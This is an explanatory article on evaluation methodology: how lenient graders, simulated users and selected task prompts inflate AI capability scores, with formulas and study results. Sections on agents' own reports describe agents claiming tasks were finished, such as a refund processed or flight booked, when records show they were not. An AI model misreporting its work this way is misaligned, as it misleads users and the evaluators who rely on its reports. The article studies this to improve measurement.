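# How uncalibrated evaluation prompts inflate AI capability scores

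## What is an evaluation prompt, and what does it mean to calibrate one?

In an automated evaluation, software gives an AI system tasks and grades the results. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers use these tests because a computer can grade thousands of answers by the same standard at little cost. The scores influence decisions to release a model or certify it as safe.

Most of the systems being tested are large language models, which are programs trained on text that also take instructions as text. A prompt is a set of these written instructions, sometimes with examples. An automated evaluation usually uses several prompts. One sets the task for the tested model, another gives a second model instructions for grading the result, and in conversational tests a third gives a model instructions for playing the human user. Rewording any of them can change the score even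 when the tested model stays the same. Calibrating a prompt means checking it against a reference that people have good reason to trust, and adjusting it if necessary.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer has built an agent for office work. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a mailbox or a spreadsheet and decides for itself what to do next. To measure how much office work the agent gets right, the developer assembles 1,000 tasks, such as moving a meeting, matching invoices to purchase orders, or cancelling an order and writing to the supplier about it.

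Each attempt starts with a task prompt, the instructions, examples and hints that the tested model receives. For example, a task prompt might be "Match these invoices to the purchase orders and list the discrepancies." A longer version might add that the discrepancies are usually in the tax column. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it the prompt, tools and memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and its harness together.

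Some office tasks need a conversation because the colleague who asks for the work leaves out some of the details. Hiring people to play that colleague is expensive, so a second model does it, following a simulated-user prompt that states who the person is, what they want and what they know. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in τ-bench, a customer-service test. A language model writes the customer's messages from a short instruction, the agent looks up and changes records through its tools, and a fixed rule then compares the final state of the database with the expected one.

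A fixed rule is enough to check a database entry, but a letter to a supplier has many acceptable versions. To evaluate outputs like the letter, the developer uses a grader, a language model that reads the output and passes or fails it (usually called an "LLM judge"). The grading prompt defines success, but the information given to the grader matters as much as the criteria. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation, and a grader that reads only the transcript can't detect the error.

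Finally, the harness averages the verdicts. If the grader accepts 690 of the 1,000 results, the developer reports a success rate of 69% as the headline number.

### Inflation, and why more tasks do not remove it

Now suppose the developer pays experienced office managers to review all 1,000 results. Their verdicts are reference labels, which are judgments by qualified people, or by a reliable test, that the evaluator treats as correct. The managers find 600 real successes and 400 real failures. The counts below compare their verdicts with the grader's.

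| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Real failures | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The grader accepts 570 of the 600 real successes, so its sensitivity is 95%. It rejects 280 of the 400 real failures, so its specificity is 70%. The other 120 failures are false passes. Inflation is the reported score minus the reference score, here 69% minus 60%, or nine percentage points. The grader is right 85% of the time, but it still inflates the score because its 120 false passes outnumber the 30 successes it wrongly rejects, leaving 90 surplus passes in 1,000.

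Chance also moves the score. With another 1,000 tasks of the same kind, the share accepted would vary, staying within about three points either way in 95 cases out of 100. At 100,000 tasks, that margin shrinks to about 0.3 of a point. The inflation stays the same because the grader still accepts 30% of the failures, so the bigger test only makes the developer more confident in the wrong number. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the international vocabulary of measurement science, has separate entries for these two kinds of error, systematic and random.

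Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated how a grader's mistakes affect error bars. Their grader had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and they simulated 10,000 tests of 1,000 items at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The ordinary 95% confidence interval around the raw score should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time, but it almost never did, except at a few levels where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers roughly cancel out.

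The grader is only one source of steady error. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) treats task creation, user simulation and grading as three layers that each lose some validity, and multiplies what remains. Losses of 30%, 20% and 25% leave at most 42% of the valid signal. Caban offers the multiplication as a heuristic and doesn't claim to have proved it. It also can't predict a headline score, because a strict grader can offset the effect of an easy simulated user.

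### What calibration means for each prompt

For a headline number, calibration means checking and adjusting a prompt, or the score it yields, against a trusted reference so that the two agree on average. The term comes from the calibration of instruments. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) emphasizes defining exactly what is being measured and the conditions under which a calibration is valid. Both points apply to prompts. If the office managers have checked a grading prompt only on invoices, nobody yet knows how well it works on letters or with a different model as the grader.

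Calibrating a grading prompt means checking its verdicts against human verdicts on the same outputs. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, show why this check has to cover the prompt as well as the grader model. They took 200 answers to questions about videos and varied only the four worked examples in the grading prompt. People accepted 56.5% of the answers. The grader accepted between 55% and 58% when one or two of the four examples showed accepted answers, and 86% when three did. On a second set of 200 answers, the grader accepted 83% with three such examples, while people accepted 63.5%. The experiment used one small grader model and only one set of examples with three accepted answers, which also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the jump may not carry over to other graders.

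An evaluation prompt can match the human acceptance rate and still misjudge many individual answers. One of the balanced prompts came within a percentage point of the human rate while making 40 false passes and 42 false rejections, so 82 of its 200 verdicts were wrong. These errors cancel in the overall score for those particular answers. They would not cancel for a system with more failures, and they matter to anyone who needs to know which answers were good.

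Reference labels also contain errors. The two people who labelled the first set for Ahmad and colleagues disagreed on 30 of the 200 answers. Another language model broke the ties, in favour of the more lenient label every time. If those labels were too lenient, the human acceptance rate is a little high and the true inflation is larger than measured.

Developers automate grading to avoid paying for 1,000 expert verdicts per test, so it is more realistic for the office managers to label 300 results. The developer rewrites the grading prompt until the grader's verdicts match the managers' on 200 of them. That match proves little, because the wording has been fitted to those 200. The remaining 100 are the held-out set, which nobody uses while writing or revising the prompt. The grader's sensitivity and specificity on those 100 are the figures to trust, though such a small set limits their precision.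 If 40 of the 100 are failures, a single verdict changes the measured specificity by 2.5 percentage points.

A simulated-user prompt needs to be calibrated against real people, because expert labels can't fix a conversation that no real colleague would have had. Real people take the simulator's place, and everything else stays the same. Zhou and colleagues did this with τ-bench by having 451 participants work through its 165 tasks with the same agent and scoring rule used for the simulated users. Any difference in success rate beyond chance then comes from the simulation.

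Task prompts are harder to calibrate than grader prompts. A grader's verdict can be wrong, but when a tested model does better under one wording than another, the difference in performance is real. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reported that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could shift accuracy by about 5%. It also reported that some laboratories used prompting methods known to raise the score. With no human verdict to compare against, the evaluator has to fix a protocol in advance and use it as the reference.

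The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, published a guide to such protocols in 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide defines a protocol as the full set of procedures in an evaluation, including which items to use, how to format the prompts and how to score the outputs. It recommends that evaluators try out prompts on two to five items, tune them on a separate 70–80% of the items, and report results only from the remaining 20–30%, which they should not look at while tuning. It calls reporting a score on the tuning items one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in this work. The guide does not cover agents, but says many of its practices also apply to them.

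What the protocol should contain depends on what the developer wants to know. If they want to know how the office agent will do for ordinary staff, who give no hints, then a hint about the tax column inflates its score. But the hint is a fair part of the test if they want to know the best the agent can achieve. These two questions have different reference scores, so we can't measure the inflation in a headline number without knowing which question it is meant to answer.

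This differs from the more common use of "calibration" in machine learning, which concerns a model's stated confidence. A model is calibrated in that sense if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model can be perfectly calibrated in this way and still get an inflated score from a lenient grader.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) combines the two meanings of calibration. It adapts expected calibration error, the standard measure of confidence calibration, to judge simulated users. The original measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The adapted version groups tasks by difficulty and averages the gaps between success rates with simulated and real users. It ignores the direction of each gap, so a simulator that overstates success by ten points on half the tasks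 and understates it by ten on the other half has an error of ten points, even though it doesn't inflate the overall success rate.

### When an unchecked prompt lowers the score

Under these definitions, the error can also lower a score. If a stricter grading prompt led the grader to accept 480 of the office agent's 600 real successes and 20 of its 400 failures, the agent would score 50%, ten percentage points below what the managers found.

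Errors of this kind occur in practice and can be large. According to Anthropic's guide, Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. The team fixed these problems and also switched to a less restrictive harness, which accounted for part of the rise to 95%.

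A biased grader can also hide an improvement. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a case where a student uses a grader to compare two versions of a prompt, one with a new feature, and sees no measurable difference. The student then labels 15 outputs per version by hand without knowing which version produced them. The labels show that an output's length affects the grader's scores, and by different amounts for the two versions. After correcting for this bias, the student finds that the new feature helps.

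Seshadri and colleagues found that a single test with simulated users overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones.

The direction of the error can reverse when only the system under test changes, as Lee and colleagues show in general form. If the original office grader, with its sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 70%, scores a much better agent with 900 real successes and 100 failures, it accepts 855 of the successes and 30 of the failures, for a measured success rate of 88.5%. The grader overstated the weaker agent's success rate by nine points but understates the stronger agent's by 1.5 points, so a comparison would show a gap of 19.5 points when the real gap is 30.

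## How does a lenient grading prompt raise a score, and by how much?

The office agent's 69% came from two groups of results: real successes that the grader recognised, and failures that it let through. The same addition gives the expected score for any agent with any pass-or-fail grader. Call the agent's true success rate θ, the grader's sensitivity q1 and its specificity q0. A share θ of the results are real successes, and the grader accepts a fraction q1 of them. The other 1 − θ are failures, and it accepts a fraction 1 − q0 of those. The expected score p is the sum:

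p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

For the office agent, that is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.69. Lee and colleagues apply the same equation to a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The table shows the scores this grader would produce for agents of different quality.

| True success rate | Points from real successes | Points from false passes | Reported score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
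| 0% | 0 | 30 | 30% | +30 |
| 20% | 18 | 24 | 42% | +22 |
| 50% | 45 | 15 | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 81 | 3 | 84% | −6 |

Solving the equation for θ turns a reported score back into an estimate of the true one, provided somebody has measured q1 and q0.

### Hard tasks and shrinking gaps

Inflation is the false passes minus the wrongly rejected successes, or (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1). Only failed attempts can become false passes, so inflation is greatest on hard tasks, where most attempts fail. In the table, an agent that fails every task scores 30%. The two kinds of error cancel when the true success rate equals (1 − q0) / ((1 − q0) + (1 − q1)). That rate is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, for the grader in the table and about 86% for the office grader, which rejects fewer good results.

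Evaluators usually want a new test to be hard enough that current systems fail most of it. A lenient grader therefore distorts the earliest scores the most, and its effect fades as models improve. A chart of those scores over time would start too high and climb too slowly.

We can rearrange the equation as p = (1 − q0) + (q1 + q0 − 1)θ, so each point of real improvement adds only q1 + q0 − 1 points to the reported score. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J, and it is 0.6 for the grader in the table. If two agents have true success rates of 20% and 90%, their reported scores differ by 42 points instead of 70. When J is zero, the grader accepts failures at the same rate as successes, and the score contains no information about the agent.

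The gap shrinks by this factor only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on both agents. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, and the grader accepts 90% of the successes of both but rejects 80% of the first agent's failures and only 60% of the second's. The first agent will score 55% and the second 65%, even though they succeed equally often.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports differences of this kind between two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. With Mistral Large as the grader, Youden's J on biology questions was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. On mathematics questions, the better model's true lead was 0.3 points, but the raw verdicts put it 4.6 points behind.

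### Vague criteria and missing reference answers

When the grading prompt defines success loosely and supplies no correct answer for comparison, the grader will often pass a plausible wrong answer because it can't detect the error.

*The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a lenient grading prompt. It tested three small models on HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question needs facts from two Wikipedia articles. The models used retrieval-augmented generation, which means they answered from passages that a search engine found in a document collection. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer using the question and the retrieved passages, but no reference answer. Its instructions were to consider whether the answer was complete and correct according to the passages, but to give a verdict on whether it was "relevant". If a question asks for an author, an answer that names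 the wrong one is still relevant in the ordinary sense of the word. The passages were often no help to the grader either, because the search found both necessary documents for only about a fifth of the questions.

The grader accepted 88% to 94% of the correct answers, depending on the model that wrote them, and also 32% to 43% of the wrong ones. It reported success rates of 52% to 57%. According to the paper's main results, the true rates were 30% to 33%, so the average inflation was a little over 20 points. (A separate table lists the true rate as 21% for all three models. That looks like a slip: it matches the share of questions with successful retrieval, and only the 30–33% figures reproduce the reported scores when put into the formula.)

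Von Däniken and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the stored answer exactly, including capital letters and any leading "the". Some of the false passes were probably good answers that the string comparison rejected, so the real inflation is probably smaller than the measured inflation.

The same grader also judged whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question, again without a reference. It accepted 77% of the sufficient sets and 17% to 19% of the insufficient ones, so it reported that 26% to 31% of sets were sufficient when the true rates were 15% to 22%. It accepted insufficient sets less than half as often as it accepted wrong answers, but because most sets were insufficient, the reported rate was still around ten points too high.

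A reference answer helps a grader catch plainly wrong answers, but helps much less with incomplete ones. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave model graders the accepted answers to 400 trivia questions and had them mark nine models' replies. They chose trivia because people rarely disagree about it; their human markers agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. They then sorted one weak model's wrong answers by type. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of the required answer. Llama 3 70B caught 97% and 23%, respectively. One example of a partial answer lists the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without the numerals that identify the last three.

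Several graders also marked a significant number of answers correct when every answer was just "Yes" or "Sure". One was Llama 2 70B, which agreed fairly well with people on ordinary answers. Thakur and colleagues suspect that a grader given an unrelated reply may instead grade the reference answer in its prompt, though they did not test this.

### A model of leniency from 2024

Thakur and colleagues also proposed a simple way to measure leniency. In their model, the grader reaches the right verdict with probability P_c. The rest of the time it in effect guesses, choosing "correct" with probability P_+. An unbiased grader would have a P_+ of 0.5, and most of the graders they tested were well above that.

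| Grader | P_c | P_+ | Implied sensitivity | Implied specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 99.7% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 98.7% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96.0% | 91% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74.1% | 94% |

The last two columns follow from the model: sensitivity is P_c + (1 − P_c)P_+, and specificity is P_c + (1 − P_c)(1 − P_+). Substituting these into the score formula gives p = P_c·θ + (1 − P_c)P_+. The reported score is therefore a weighted average of the true success rate, θ, and P_+, the rate at which the grader marks answers correct when it guesses. P_c equals Youden's J, the factor by which gaps shrink. The grader's errors cancel when the true success rate equals P_+. For Llama 2 70B, P_+ is 99%, so using it as a grader inflates the score of nearly every system.

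These graders are now old, and the values are for short trivia answers graded against a reference. Separating the two parameters is still useful, because a grader can make few mistakes and still make nearly all of them in the same direction. But the model treats every mistake as a random guess, and the results on partial answers show that mistakes are concentrated in particular kinds of failure. If a system produces many partial answers, its score will be inflated more than P_+ suggests.

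### Rating scales without anchors

Many grading prompts use a rating scale, such as 1 to 5, instead of pass or fail. An anchored scale defines each number, ideally with an example. Without these definitions, the prompt doesn't specify what separates a 3 from a 4, and different grading models use different thresholds.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with six clinicians as graders of answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Some of the answers came from language models and some from other clinicians. Both groups of graders rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus and understanding of local context. The prompts were deliberately simple, so the results describe untuned model graders.

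Across all criteria, the odds of a higher rating were 5.8 times as high with Gemini 2.5 Pro as with the clinicians, and about a third as high with GPT-5. Gemini was too lenient on eight of the eleven criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. Williams and colleagues counted a grader as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if they were at least 95% confident that its expected rating was within 0.2 points of the clinicians' expected rating. The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four of the eleven. A developer could therefore raise or lower the headline score considerably by switching the grader, without changing the rubric or the answers.

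Almost every model gave every answer a perfect mark for freedom from demographic bias, while the clinicians saw problems in some of the answers. All the models except GPT-5 were also too lenient about irrelevant content, and Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS favoured longer answers much more strongly than the clinicians did.

The clinicians are an imperfect reference too. They agreed with one another only modestly (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), less than the models agreed among themselves (0.53). They also tended to rate answers by fellow clinicians higher than those by language models. If they marked the models' answers down unfairly, a grader without that bias would look lenient by comparison.

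It is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the scale. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, for which clinicians wrote separate yes-or-no criteria for each case. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 matched human graders on all 34 HealthBench criteria examined. The two studies also differ in cases, countries and grader models, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

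### Reliance on the agent's own report

Graders may also pass an agent's failures because an agent usually ends by describing what it has done, and a grader may accept that description without checking it, as in the earlier example of the flight that was never booked.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as graders of computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Agents from four model families carried out human-written instructions on websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows desktops. Three people independently reviewed each recorded run, including every screenshot, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. This left 1,019 labelled runs, 43% of them successes. Each model then received the last five screenshots of a run, along with the agent's step-by-step reasoning and actions.

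In two-thirds of their errors, the graders accepted an unfinished task as finished. This was every grader's most common error and made up at least 48% of each grader's mistakes. Overall, the graders wrongly accepted three runs for every one they wrongly rejected, though the ratio fell to about two to one for the strongest graders. The mix of runs explains little of the overall imbalance, since failures outnumbered successes in the set by only about four to three.

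Sun and colleagues report each grader's sensitivity and specificity, so we can use the formula to estimate how each would affect a reported score. The table gives these estimates for four of the graders at three true success rates. The middle rate, 43%, is the rate in the study's own set.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported when the true rate is 10% | Reported when it is 43% | Reported when it is 90% |
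|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 19% | 46% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 38% | 59% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 58% | 74% | 95% |
| The strictest of the 27 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 14% | 36% | 66% |

The most accurate grader adds two or three points on this mix of runs, while a small open model used as the grader adds 30. When the true success rate is 10%, even the most accurate grader nearly doubles the score.

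These projections assume that a grader's error rates stay the same when the tasks get harder, which is probably false. The study includes a subset of 284 difficult runs, mostly ones the human annotators had disagreed on. About 30% of these runs were successes. Claude Opus 4.8 caught only 70% of the failures, GPT-4o caught 17% and Qwen3-VL-30B caught 1.5%. With those rates, the formula gives reported scores of about 42%, 85% and 99%. The researchers picked these runs because they are deceptive, so no ordinary test would inflate scores this much. But an agent whose failures look like successes would move an ordinary test's scores in that direction.

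Sun and colleagues removed parts of the record to find out what the graders relied on. Changing the number or choice of screenshots altered 5–7% of the verdicts, no more than running the same grader twice with some randomness. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions altered 22.7%. The researchers conclude that the graders follow the agent's narrative more than the screen, and that a confident closing claim is therefore enough to win a pass. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, because accuracy fell by 7.2 points without the text, which suggests that the text helped the graders on balance. Removing only the reasoning and keeping the list of actions lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points.

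### Can graders tell false success from real success?

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tests the effect of the agent's claims more directly. It studies false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task when the records show that it has not. Its main source is tau2-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service test, in which a program checks the final state of the database. Of 9,876 published runs, 1,730 failed. In 616 of these failures, the agent ended with a message such as "your refund has been processed" and did not admit a problem. Text patterns identified these messages, and a human check of 200 failures agreed with the patterns 91.5% of the time.

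Advani then gave five grader models a sample of about 300 runs under five prompt conditions. In one, the prompt was just a question about whether the agent had completed the task. In another, the graders didn't see the agent's final message, and in a third they saw nothing the agent had written. In the other two, the prompt instructed the grader to work through a checklist or to go through the conversation turn by turn.

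The study measures how well graders distinguish false successes from real ones using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a grader rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best of the 25 combinations of grader and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's final message removed, scored 0.640, and five combinations scored below 0.5. In a further test, three of the graders received the full task specification, including requirements the agent had never seen. Compared with the plain prompt, Sonnet's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.63, GPT-4o's rose from 0.49 to 0.53, and Llama 3.3 70B's did not change.

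The graders were responding to wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, their "completed" ratings for failed runs were 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent ended with confident language than when it admitted defeat. But removing the final message improved the AUROC of four of the five graders only slightly and made the fifth worse, so the closing claim cannot fully explain the graders' errors. The transcripts also contained more information than the graders used. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks, though this fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

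Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld, a test in which coding agents use simulated personal apps. This result is weaker evidence than it appears because the AppWorld sample contains no real successes. The AUROC instead compares failures that the agent claimed as successes with failures that the agent acknowledged. A grader that correctly failed every run would rate the two groups about the same, so its AUROC would be about 0.5.

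Graders did little better than chance in Advani's test, while the best in OSReward reached nearly 90% accuracy. The main reason for the gap is the choice of runs. Advani's test leaves out the failures that agents admitted, which are easy to catch, and keeps those that sound like successes. OSReward's difficult subset is similar, and there the average grader's accuracy fell to 52%. Advani's graders were also mostly older models. An AUROC can't go into the score formula because it measures how well a grader ranks runs, not how many failures it would pass.

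The share of failures that agents present as successes also varies between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking on tau2-bench. If graders pass such failures more readily than others, they will give Qwen3-Max-Thinking more undeserved passes per failure than GPT-5.2, skewing a comparison of the two in Qwen's favour. Neither study measured this effect on a ranking, but it follows from the formula when specificity varies between models.

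False successes also varied by domain in tau2-bench, making up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. The telecom rate may be lower because the simulated customer can check whether the problem is fixed. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one domain allowed such a check, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

Adding more graders does little to fix these errors, because the graders tend to make the same ones. In OSReward, a majority vote of the top three graders beat the best single grader by about one percentage point. In the Rwandan study, a weighted panel matched the clinicians on five criteria instead of four, while an equally weighted panel matched them on only one. Rewriting the prompt is more promising, although Advani's checklist barely helped.

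### What happened when people checked web agents

Published success rates for web agents can be much higher than the rates found when people judge the agents' work. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 realistic tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge whether agents had succeeded. The success rates were far lower than those reported for leading agents on WebVoyager, an earlier web test. Apart from OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7, many of the recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Xue and colleagues concluded that earlier results had been too optimistic.

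The drop can't be attributed to grader leniency alone, because the tasks also changed and WebVoyager's could be easier. Isolating the grader's effect would require grading the same runs twice, once with the model and once with people, as Sun and colleagues did for computer use.

Later scores on the same tasks were also modest. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 evaluations on Online-Mind2Web, covering 12 models and two harnesses. SeeAct was again competitive and came first with GPT-5 at 42.3%. The newer Browser-Use harness with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% and cost about nine times as much. But a modest score can still be inflated. The grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would report 42% for an agent that actually succeeds 20% of the time.

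### Graders that are too strict

Leniency is the more common fault in these studies, but some graders are too harsh. GPT-5 graded more harshly than the Rwandan clinicians, and was harsher still when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, while MedGemma was more lenient in Kinyarwanda. In OSReward, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were among the few graders that caught more failures than most but also rejected more good runs. In the 2024 trivia study, JudgeLM 7B marked answers wrong about four times out of five when it was guessing.

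Even a grader that leans towards "correct" can wrongly reject more answers than it wrongly accepts if most of the answers are right. Thakur and colleagues found that the graders that agreed best with people wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted. By their model, GPT-4 Turbo would do this whenever more than 69% of the answers were correct.

How strict a grader is also depends partly on how success is defined. The OSReward annotators failed any run in which the agent gave a correct answer without obtaining or checking it in the software, and the grading prompt included the same rule. An evaluator who only cares whether the answer is right would count some of those runs as successes, and by that standard a grader that followed the rule perfectly would understate the score.

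Even a strict grader can inflate a score. The strictest grader in OSReward rejected more than a quarter of the real successes and passed 7.8% of the failures. On the study's own mix of runs, it would report a success rate of 36% instead of the true 43%. But when the true rate is below about 22%, its false passes outnumber the successes it rejects, so the reported rate is too high.

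## When do the instructions given to the tested model overstate its ability?

A task prompt can make the reported score too high even when every success is real, whereas a lenient grader inflates the score by counting failures as successes. This can happen when an evaluator tries many prompts on the test set and reports only the best score, when the prompt contains part of the solution, or when one model gets a prompt or harness that suits it and its rivals don't.

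### Reporting the best of many prompts

Suppose the developer of the office agent writes ten equally good task prompts and runs them all on the test. Any differences between their scores are luck. If the scores are independent and normally distributed around the true success rate, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will exceed the true rate by about 3 points on average, because the highest of ten such scores has an expected value 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

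| Prompts tried | Average chance gain, standard deviation of 2 points | Average chance gain, standard deviation of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

A success rate near 60% has a standard deviation of 2 points on a test of 600 tasks and 3 points on a test of about 270. The inflation from picking the best prompt halves when the test has four times as many tasks, whereas the inflation from a lenient grader does not shrink as the test grows. The table probably overstates the gain for tests of those sizes, because the prompts usually share the same tasks. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers all ten scores together, and only the luck that differs between prompts adds to the gain from picking the highest.

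Real prompts are rarely equally good. Suppose the ten prompts' true success rates average 60% and also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best measured score will then average about 64.4%, but half of the 4.4-point gain will be luck, so the winning prompt will score about 62.2% on new tasks. Only people who use that prompt will get the remaining 2.2-point gain. Staff who word their requests differently will still get about 60%. The reported score is therefore 2.2 points too high as a measure of the chosen prompt and 4.4 points too high as a measure of ordinary use.

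In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between asking which prompt scored best on the tasks used in the search and asking what score to expect on new tasks after rerunning the whole search and using whichever prompt it returns. An evaluator can use the winning prompt's score to answer only the first question. Statisticians call the mistake of using it to answer the second the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

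The error accumulates when a search runs for many rounds. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies loops that repeatedly generate changes to a system and keep the ones that score well. After 19 rounds, the gains on the items used for selection exceeded the gains on 300 held-out items by 10.8 points on average with a small selection set, and by 1.8 points with the largest. Leaderboards also select by score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that among models of equal ability, those near the top tend to have inflated scores and those near the bottom deflated ones.

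*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains why prompts need held-out data, though people sometimes assume they don't because the model isn't being trained. The model learns nothing from the labelled examples, but the researcher uses them to choose the prompt, and that choice favours prompts that scored well on them by luck.

### How the criticism began, and the size of the effect now

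The criticism dates back to claims that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that researchers often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt, and didn't count them. They gave nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, sentences to complete, such as "The birthplace of Dante was". They had about 12 candidate prompts for each of 41 types of fact. When they chose prompts using only five examples, accuracy was 5–7 points lower than with the best prompt. This gained them only 20–40% of the possible improvement from an average prompt to the best one.

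Most of the best prompt's lead reflects a real difference between prompts, but some of it may be luck, because they identified that prompt by its held-out accuracy. They objected that a score attributed to five examples depended on many more.

*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) looked for signs of selection in the published scores of six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The study tested each model on 11 datasets, with about 40 reasonable prompts per dataset, and compared the results with scores on a public leaderboard that lets developers supply their own prompts. Most models' published scores tended to be above the median score across these prompts. When one model used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third.

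Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that a developer may overstate a model's ability without intending to cheat, by reporting the score from the prompt that worked best during development. Some published scores were far below the median across the 40 prompts because the default prompt suited the model badly. The median only roughly approximates what a typical user would get, since all six models are small and language models wrote the prompts.

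The prompt's wording seems to matter less for current chat models on simple question-and-answer tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

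So an evaluator who published the 80% would mostly be reporting luck. Evaluators have many chances to do this because they don't share a standard prompt. Of four popular software libraries that Epoch AI compared, two had prompts with an instruction to think step by step, and the default temperatures across the four ranged from 0 to 1.

### Hints, examples and answer choices

A prompt can also raise a score by supplying part of the solution, as the hint about the tax column does for the office agent. The gain is real and will recur on new invoices, so a held-out set can't show that it came from the hint.

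Researchers disagree about whether such hints inflate scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix 500 real bugs in public software projects. The agent receives the original bug report, which sometimes suggests a fix. Aleithan and colleagues called this "solution leak" and argued that it made the test too easy. Brand and Denain disagree in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), because suggested fixes are common in real bug reports and many projects ask for them. Both positions are reasonable for different uses of the score. A hint that maintainers normally receive inflates an estimate of how well the agent diagnoses bugs by itself, but not of how well it fixes well-reported bugs.

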